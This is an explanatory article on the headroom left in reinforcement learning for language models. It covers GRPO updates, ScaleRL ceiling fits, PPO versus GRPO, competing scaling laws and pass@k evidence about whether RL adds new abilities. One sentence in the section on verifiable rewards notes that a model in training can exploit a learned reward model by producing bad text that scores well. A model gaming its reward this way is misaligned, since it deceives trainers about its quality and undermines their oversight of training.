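# How much further known reinforcement learning methods can improve language models

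## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what headroom means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers build it in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained to get tasks right. The overview *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains that prediction error in pretraining falls along a power law as developers add parameters, text and computation, so they can estimate how good a larger model will be before they train it.

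Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers had used RL on language models for years, mainly to produce answers that human raters preferred. From late 2024 they used it to teach reasoning. OpenAI's o1, and then DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their results in mathematics and programming improved as developers did more of this training.

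How much further reinforcement learning can improve language models is disputed. One view is that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem solver without any new idea. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the AI laboratories' current bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The other view is that the remaining weaknesses call for a different way of learning. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and its successor o3, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models lack a good mechanism for updating their knowledge after they fail.

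### Tasks, checks and attempts

RL needs a source of scores. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate the rankings. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes how DeepSeek trained for reasoning with a simple program in place of the reward model, which makes the reward verifiable. Such a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds theorem provers as another way to check answers. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A fixed check takes little compute. It also avoids a weakness of reward models, which a model in training can learn to exploit by producing bad text that scores well.

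An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the check that scores the result. For a mathematics problem, this is little more than a question and an answer key. Environments for computer work take substantial engineering. To simulate banking websites, for example, trainers must build user flows covering almost every conceivable step before the model can practise (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

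DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, is a nearly pure example of RL training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, with rule-based rewards for correct results and the right format. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version people use, DeepSeek added further training stages, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL run for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

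After training, a model also uses computation every time it answers, mostly on its chain of thought. This is called inference compute, and RL tends to increase it. In a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, RL gave a notable boost with the length of the chain held fixed, and a much larger one by letting the model make productive use of chains about 30 times longer. So part of what looks like a gain from training requires extra computation for every question.

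Researchers often measure a model's success by pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. If a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains that RL with right-or-wrong rewards maximises the probability of success in a single attempt. Pass@1 can therefore rise a long way while pass@k at large k hardly moves. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable.

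### One update, with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in published work. GRPO descends from proximal policy optimization, which trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem as the estimate.

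Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one problem and 4 are correct. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each attempt its advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the group: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for a correct attempt and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for a wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(4 × 12)/16, or about 0.433. The advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. (The two sides balance, since 4 × 1.73 equals 12 × 0.58 apart from rounding.)

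Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The software then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the four correct attempts become more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the twelve wrong ones become less probable. This is crude because unproductive steps in a correct attempt earn the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Only averaging over many attempts and many problems separates the useful steps from the unproductive ones.

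How much a model learns from one problem depends on how evenly its attempts split between correct and wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that if k of G attempts are correct, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. That multiplier is the same standard deviation. Here is the arithmetic for groups of 16:

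| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

### How a run uses up its tasks

The top and bottom rows matter most for headroom. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, although the developer has spent compute on 16 rollouts.

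As training brings a model closer to solving a problem every time, more of its groups of attempts all succeed and give no training signal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.25 and 16 attempts that is 1%, so the problem nearly always gives a signal. Once training has raised p to 0.95, 44% of groups are unanimous, and at 0.99, 85% are. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight, a common size, would give no signal.

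A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (2025) that the share of problems with a perfect score kept rising during training, which left fewer useful problems in each batch. They responded by drawing more problems until the batch was full of ones with mixed results. This makes better use of the problems that remain but does not add any, so a long enough run still needs harder or different problems.

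Whether a hard problem counts as "never solved" depends on how many times the model tries it. A problem with a 5% success rate produces no correct attempt in 44% of groups of 16, but in only about 4% of groups of 64. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, hard problems mostly provide no training signal because the sample is too small, and it gives them more attempts. This helps with problems the model can occasionally solve. If the success rate is one in ten thousand, it requires thousands of rollouts per problem, and if the rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. Which problems RL can learn from therefore depends heavily on the base model.

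### Four senses of headroom

Headroom is the improvement that known methods can still produce. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much headroom is left, because the word can mean at least four things.

Within-run headroom is the gap between a run's current score and its ceiling. As training continues with the same model, recipe and tasks, the score climbs and then flattens out. Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to this climb. The curve's upper limit is the ceiling, which holds only for a given model and set of training data. If a run scores 50% and its ceiling is 60%, it has ten points of headroom, and more computation will not raise the score above 60%.

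Ceiling headroom is how far known changes can raise that limit. These include a larger base model, room for longer chains of thought, and a better recipe. The recipe is the full set of choices about loss function, batch size, numerical precision, length limits and task selection. In the DAPO team's experiments, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, when trained with plain GRPO, and 50% with a handful of modifications.

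One of those modifications loosened a safety limit on how much a token's probability can change in an update. Under the usual setting, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the limit has no effect on a token at 90%, so unusual continuations have little chance to become more likely. Raising the upper limit slightly kept the model's attempts more varied and increased the score from 36% to 38%. The last modification, selecting problems with mixed results, increased it from 42% to 50%. These scores come from a single exam, and the contribution of each step may depend on the order in which the team added them. Because they are final scores, they also don't show how much of the gain came from a higher ceiling and how much from faster progress towards one. Even so, the first result was far below what the method achieved with the modifications.

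Task headroom is how many more kinds of work developers can turn into environments. A model that has stopped improving at competition mathematics may have had no training in bookkeeping. An environment needs a way to check the result, and GRPO requires many attempts from the same starting point, but plenty of real work happens only once. The value of task headroom also depends on transfer, because a new environment is worth more if practice in it improves the model at other kinds of task.

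Affordable headroom is the improvement that someone can pay for. Hard problems are expensive to learn from even when they are learnable. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts to yield 95% of the signal that a very large group of attempts would give, while one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. If the harder problem also takes ten times as many tokens per attempt, one update on it costs about 60 times as much. An improvement that would require a thousand times present spending counts as headroom in the other senses, but it is nearly irrelevant to affordable headroom.

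The four also affect one another. A larger base model will usually raise the ceiling, and it may occasionally solve a problem that the smaller one never solved, which makes that problem usable for training again. But each of its rollouts takes more compute.

### Known methods and new ideas

Known methods are techniques that researchers have published or that developers already use. The term also covers bigger models, longer runs, more tasks and engineering fixes. One such fix is to compute the model's final layer in 32-bit precision both when generating attempts and when computing updates. RL systems usually use different software for these two steps, and small numerical differences lead the two programs to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch distorts it. The higher precision reduces this distortion.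 Neither this fix nor a larger batch required a new theory of learning, and Khatri and colleagues describe their whole recipe as a combination of existing methods. Much of the current literature also makes modest changes to known methods. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems, which takes fewer than 30 lines of changes to the DAPO code.

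Continual learning from deployment would be a conceptual advance. Patel complains that models barely improve from the experience they gather in use, even though that is where they do organisations' real work and make their real mistakes. Developers cannot simply use GRPO for this, because it trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task. A lawyer learns something from a single trial, but GRPO would need the same case argued perhaps 16 times before the same jury, and real work rarely allows that kind of repetition.

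Another candidate is a training objective that identifies which step was good. The podcast episode *Eric Jang*, about rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, compares AlphaGo's training with RL on a language model. AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, so each move has its own target. RL on a language model has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens earned the reward.

The line between these clear cases is hard to draw. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) proposes self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, to address the sparse signal from right-or-wrong rewards. The method is known in the sense that it has been published, but it also introduces a new training objective. It seems reasonable to count such a technique as known for the results it has already achieved, and to treat any larger success as a future discovery.

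The line between known methods and new inventions is also unclear for continual learning. Some researchers think continual learning may be unnecessary, because a model with a long enough context window could hold six months of on-the-job experience as text, without any change to its parameters. It is debatable whether a window that long would be an extension of existing methods or a new invention.

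Others expect continual learning to arrive gradually. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, spoke with John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, who all work for companies that train models. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news summary of the conversation, gives O'Neill's example of Composer, a model from the software company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests the model on internal benchmarks and deploys the new version if it has improved. The three expect release cycles to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point continual learning would in effect be solved. But O'Neill also reports that after hundreds of small updates some training methods make a model lose general abilities, and that RL, which preserves them better, adds little new knowledge. If faster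 updating requires solving these problems, the solution may well be a new idea rather than more frequent use of known methods.

O'Neill's comparison with Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, suggests why it is hard to tell whether gains come from known methods or new ideas. That smooth growth depended on many separate technical breakthroughs. A steady trend in language model scores could likewise include new ideas that nobody recognized as new when they were introduced, and extending the trend would then assume that more such ideas will follow.

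## Meta's ScaleRL study: predicting where a training run levels off

A training curve can show two of the four kinds of headroom: how far a run still is from its ceiling, and how far a change of model or recipe moves that ceiling. Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, made the most thorough attempt to measure these, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They wanted to make RL as predictable as pretraining, and their work produced the ScaleRL recipe.

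### Fitting the curve

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held out 1,000 of the problems at random and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the average pass rate was its score. They then fitted this formula, a sigmoid or S-shaped curve, to the scores:

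R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute spent so far, R(C) is the score at that point, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around C_mid.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 2. (Apart from the starting score, which is made up, these are close to the values for the standard ScaleRL run: a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,542 and a B of 1.92.)

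| GPU-hours | Multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.5 | 20% | 36.0% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50% | 45.0% |
| 7,500 | 3 | 90% | 57.0% |
| 25,000 | 10 | 99% | 59.7% |

Going from 7,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours more than triples the compute and adds 2.7 points. So a run has made most of its possible gain by the time it has used a few multiples of C_mid. How quickly it gets there depends on B. When B is 1, a run reaches 75% of the gain at three times C_mid, 91% at ten times, and 99% at 99 times.

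The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and don't yet follow the S-shape. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half stayed close to the predicted curve. They did the same with a larger model, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and following the run to 45,000.

This was an easier test than it sounds. The curve fitted to the long run, with B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, puts 93% of the model's total gain before the halfway mark and 98% before the end. The total gain can't be more than 64.5 points, so the second half should have added about three points at most. It is still useful to know that training stayed stable, since several rival recipes broke down much earlier, and that there was no late surge in performance. A forecast from, say, 5,000 GPU-hours,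 when the model had made about a fifth of its gain, would have been harder.

The team trained the same recipe three times to see how much the ceiling varies by chance. The fitted ceilings varied by up to ±1.5 points, and the team adopted ±2 points (0.02 on their scale) as the margin of error. Several differences between recipes are smaller than this margin.

### What raised the ceiling

Three changes to the finished recipe raised the ceiling by more than the margin of error:

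| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (8B model, batch size 768, about 14,000 tokens of output) | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The larger model made the biggest difference. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, about 17 billion. It overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in design as well as size, so the ten points aren't purely an effect of scale, and one larger model isn't enough to show how the ceiling would keep changing as models grow. Even Scout is a modest model to generalise from. A controlled experiment in chess tests more directly how much the pretrained model determines what RL can achieve.

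Larger batches and longer outputs raise the ceiling but slow early progress. The fitted curves put the run with a batch size of 768 at 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the run with a batch size of 2,048 at 21%. A developer who compared them at that point would pick the smaller batch and end up with the lower ceiling. The small-batch runs' scores on outside benchmarks also leveled off early, while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising.

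Earlier in the project, when the recipe was less developed, other changes had raised the ceiling too. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss function with CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, also helped a great deal. DAPO drops a token from the update if its probability changes beyond a limit, whereas CISPO keeps every token and caps its weight. The ceiling rose again when the team left unanimous groups out of the loss calculation, and when they permanently dropped any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time.

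Other choices mostly affected speed. These included how to average the loss over tokens and attempts, whether to divide advantages by a standard deviation, and whether to penalise long answers or cut them off. The largest gain in speed came from PipelineRL, a system that sends each new version of the model straight to the processors generating attempts. They continue their half-finished answers with the new parameters, so less hardware sits idle and the run approaches roughly the same ceiling sooner.

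### Why removing one improvement made little difference

Once the team had the full recipe, they removed its improvements one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had the same ceiling to within the two-point margin, even the one without 32-bit precision, which had added nine points before.

A likely explanation is that several of the improvements repair the same fault. The 32-bit fix makes the ratio between the two systems' token probabilities more accurate. This matters a lot with a loss like DAPO's, because a small error in the ratio can push a token past the limit and out of the update. It matters less with CISPO, which keeps the token in the update, so the error only changes its weight slightly. A recipe with either repair avoids most of the damage, so adding the other does little. Khatri and colleagues do report large gains from the precision fix with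 losses like GRPO's and DAPO's.

Most of the first comparisons also ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because the early baseline became unstable at about that point, when more than 10% of its attempts exceeded the length limit. A ceiling of 52% extrapolated from such a run partly reflects a recipe that was about to fail. It would be wrong to assume that any developer could add nine points to a sound recipe.

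 The gain shows what the fault had been costing, and a developer who has already fixed it another way should expect much less.

The removed parts still had some value. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss lowered the fitted B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stayed the same, the run would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain. On Scout, the version without 32-bit precision did worse, so a fix that is redundant in one model can matter in another.

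This suggests that fixing flaws in the training recipe raises the ceiling substantially only until the recipe is sound. After that, the changes that still raised the ceiling were a larger model, longer outputs and larger batches, all of which require more compute.

### PPO and GRPO: a gain that shrinks with the batch

A comparison of the two best-known RL algorithms suggests the same. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network, called the critic, which GRPO drops. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested when the critic is worth using. Only 96 of their more than 1,200 training runs involved language models. The rest used small networks on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

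PPO's critic makes updates less noisy because it can credit individual steps, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. But the critic's estimates are sometimes wrong, which biases the updates. A larger batch averages out noise but not this bias. So PPO should outperform GRPO with small batches, and GRPO should catch up as batches grow.

Wei and colleagues estimate the expected alignment between an update and the ideal direction as roughly c/√(1 + ν/B), where B is now the number of attempts in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that an unlimited batch would give. A critic lowers ν but can also lower c. In a simulated running task, GRPO's ν was 144 when an attempt lasted 5 actions and 4,032 when it lasted 200. If c is 1, a batch of 128 gives an alignment of 0.69 on the short task and 0.18 on the long one, while a batch of 2,048 gives 0.97 and 0.58.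 GRPO therefore needs much larger batches on long tasks to reach the same alignment.

The language model runs fitted this pattern. In the runs that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, and GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. The other runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns. In those runs, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

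When compute is limited, a critic can substantially reduce how much a training run needs. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch of 2,048, however, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. A critic therefore makes further improvement possible for a developer with little compute, but adds little for one who can already run large batches. This could change as tasks get longer, because GRPO then needs a larger batch to catch up. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and all the runs had a fixed number of steps, so they don't show whether a critic changes the score at which training levels off.

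### A law with no ceiling

A sigmoid always has a ceiling, so fitting one will produce a value for A whether or not the data contain much evidence of levelling off. The main alternative is the log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score, and B_lin is the slope. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta has reported gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model. The law can't hold forever, because scores can't exceed 100%, but it could hold for any amount of compute that anyone can afford.

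Early in a run the two laws are almost impossible to tell apart. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the sigmoid bends upwards before C_mid and downwards after it, so around C_mid it is nearly straight. The table compares a sigmoid with B at 1 to a straight line drawn through its first three points:

| Compute as a multiple of C_mid | Sigmoid: share of the total gain | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
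| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 94% | 117% |

If the total gain is 30 points, the laws differ by only one point at four times C_mid, which noise in a training run can easily hide. At eight times C_mid, they differ by more than three points. A developer needs data from well past the midpoint to see the bend, and by then most of the gain has happened.

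Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws as part of a wider study of which problems RL helps a model solve. They trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run they added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

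Both laws fitted well up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run with added coding problems levelled off and stayed closer to the sigmoid, possibly because it was further along its curve. By step 200 the mixed run had gone from 14% to 46% on the AIME 2024 exam, while the mathematics-only run had reached 33%. But two runs followed for less than one doubling can't establish which law holds in general.

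The predicted room for improvement in the mixed run's AIME scores depends heavily on the choice of law. The sigmoid fitted to them has a ceiling of 46.6%, and the model had already scored 46.2% at step 200. The log-linear law fitted to the same scores adds 6.6 points with every doubling. Both fits explain about 98% of the variation in the data, so a developer could not have determined from the scores up to step 200 whether the run had almost no room left to improve or plenty.

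Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% for the mixed run when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint was far beyond the end of the run. They warn against reading such values as long-run ceilings. They also prove that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability between solution strategies, both laws are good approximations over a limited range of compute, which helps explain why researchers keep finding good fits to each.

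Khatri and colleagues have stronger evidence of a ceiling, because their long run continued to about nine times the compute at its midpoint and flattened. Their estimate of the ceiling still depended on the formula they fitted. They also tried a power law, R = A − D/C^B, in which D is a constant and the score approaches A more gradually. Fitting it to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%, while starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 74%. The run levelled off near 65%, as the sigmoid had predicted.

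### Larger models, repeated problems and other subjects

That failed power law is relevant to a study covering a much wider range of model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO. They tracked the error rate L, the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, and found that it fell as a power law:

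log L = −k × log C + E

Each doubling of compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 2^(−k), and E sets the starting level. If k were 0.1, a doubling would cut the error rate by about 7%, such as from 40% to 37.3%. Halving the error rate would take about a thousand times as much compute. The law fit the results very closely, and a version fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The law also held for Meta's Llama 3 models.

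But this is the power law above with A set to 100%. An error rate that follows it shrinks towards zero, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. In the long ScaleRL run, a curve of this shape fit the first half well but gave a badly wrong prediction of where the run would end. So the results of Tan and colleagues are better evidence about the speed of learning than about its limit.

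They found that larger models learn more from each unit of compute, with diminishing returns. The slope k rises with the number of parameters N as K_max/(1 + N₀/N), where K_max is the highest slope any model could reach and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model three times that size reaches three quarters of K_max. In the experiments, the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

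They also tested how often a model can practise on the same problems. Holding the total amount of training constant, they compared many problems seen once with fewer problems seen repeatedly. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the model began to overfit, doing worse on problems it had not seen. The ScaleRL curves also come from a fixed set of problems. One pass took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, so the 16,000-hour runs went through the set about ten times. Repetition alone probably didn't make them level off. They may have run out of problems that were still hard enough to learn from, in which case new problems might have raised the ceiling.

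What a model learns from mathematics problems also carries over poorly to other subjects. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training improved scores on mathematics tests from school level to competition level, but scores in coding and science hardly moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The ScaleRL ceilings come from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so we can infer little from them about how far RL could improve a model at anything else.

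Adding code to the training problems had mixed effects on mathematics scores. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a model trained on mathematics and 5,000 coding problems scored 13 points higher on AIME 2024 at step 200 than one trained on mathematics alone. Khatri and colleagues found a mathematics ceiling of 59.5% when training on both subjects and 61.0% when training on mathematics alone, a difference within their margin of error. The two teams used different models, problems and tests, and the higher score at step 200 may reflect faster learning rather than a higher ceiling.

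## The repeated-sampling test: new abilities or old ones made reliable

The ScaleRL curves track an average pass rate, which can rise either because the model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it or because it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. To tell these two cases apart, researchers measure coverage, which is pass@k with k in the hundreds, before and after RL. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, coverage should rise.

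*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL usually lowers the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Much of the case that RL adds little to what a model learned in pretraining rests on this result.

### Higher scores, fewer solvable problems

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and compared them with versions that other teams had trained with RL. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If c of n attempts were correct, they estimated pass@k as the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

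With one attempt per problem, the RL models scored higher than the base models, in some cases by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on coding and on math problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

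The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and holding out another 821:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

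A made-up benchmark with two problems shows how one change in a model can produce both trends. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model: share solved | RL model: share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
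| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model does almost three times as well as the base model, but from seven attempts onwards it does worse. Training could cause this. With groups of eight attempts, the base model would solve the second problem at least once in only 15% of groups, so that problem rarely contributes to an update. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing how the model approaches every problem.

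### The argument that the base model is a limit

Yue and colleagues count a problem as solvable by a model if the model solves it at least once in a large but practical number of attempts. By this standard, the 7B base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Its RL version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. On a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

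They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probability. For two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most likely answers. From all this they infer that RL selects among lines of reasoning the base model already produces, and that the base model therefore limits what RL can achieve.

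Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every k. Distillation is useful to a developer who is catching up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill.

The evidence for a limit is weaker than the evidence for the crossing curves. The claim about perplexity rests on only two problems, and the fall in coverage may be partly due to the small training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps repeat the 2,000 problems about 29 times, slightly more than the 25 repetitions that Tan and colleagues found harmless. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, which looks like overfitting. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly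 exceeded the base model's coverage on held-out problems while more than doubling its pass@1.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limit, RL could still improve this model a lot. The base model solved 69.1% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts, while the best score after RL was 28.3% in one attempt. Solving every problem the base model solved, but on the first attempt, would add another 41 points. By that measure, RL had achieved less than a third of the improvement their limit allows. Some of the 69.1% comes from lucky guesses, so the real limit is lower, but none of the six algorithms came close to it.

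### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can seriously inflate coverage when k is large. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage therefore overstates what base models can do. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

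They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the RL version that the DAPO team had trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks and not at all on Minerva.

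Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. In a large group, the average advantage is (0.90 − 0.41)/0.49 = +1.00 for attempts with correct reasoning and −0.43 for those with flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RL can also strengthen a bad habit from pretraining if the habit happens to produce right answers.

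Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the 7B base model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. This shows that base models' rare successes can come from sound reasoning, but 31 problems are too few to establish how often they do on hard exams. The evidence from Wen and colleagues covers many more attempts but depends on the judge model's accuracy. Approving flawed solutions would have helped the base model at large K, so such errors probably don't explain the gap. But the judge could also have rejected sound solutions from the base model, whose reasoning may look less like the DeepSeek-R1 text the judge was trained on.

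Coding is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues still found that base models caught up on coding problems. But Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, a model whose developers reported a lasting lead on recent coding problems. So guessing explains at most part of the disagreement.

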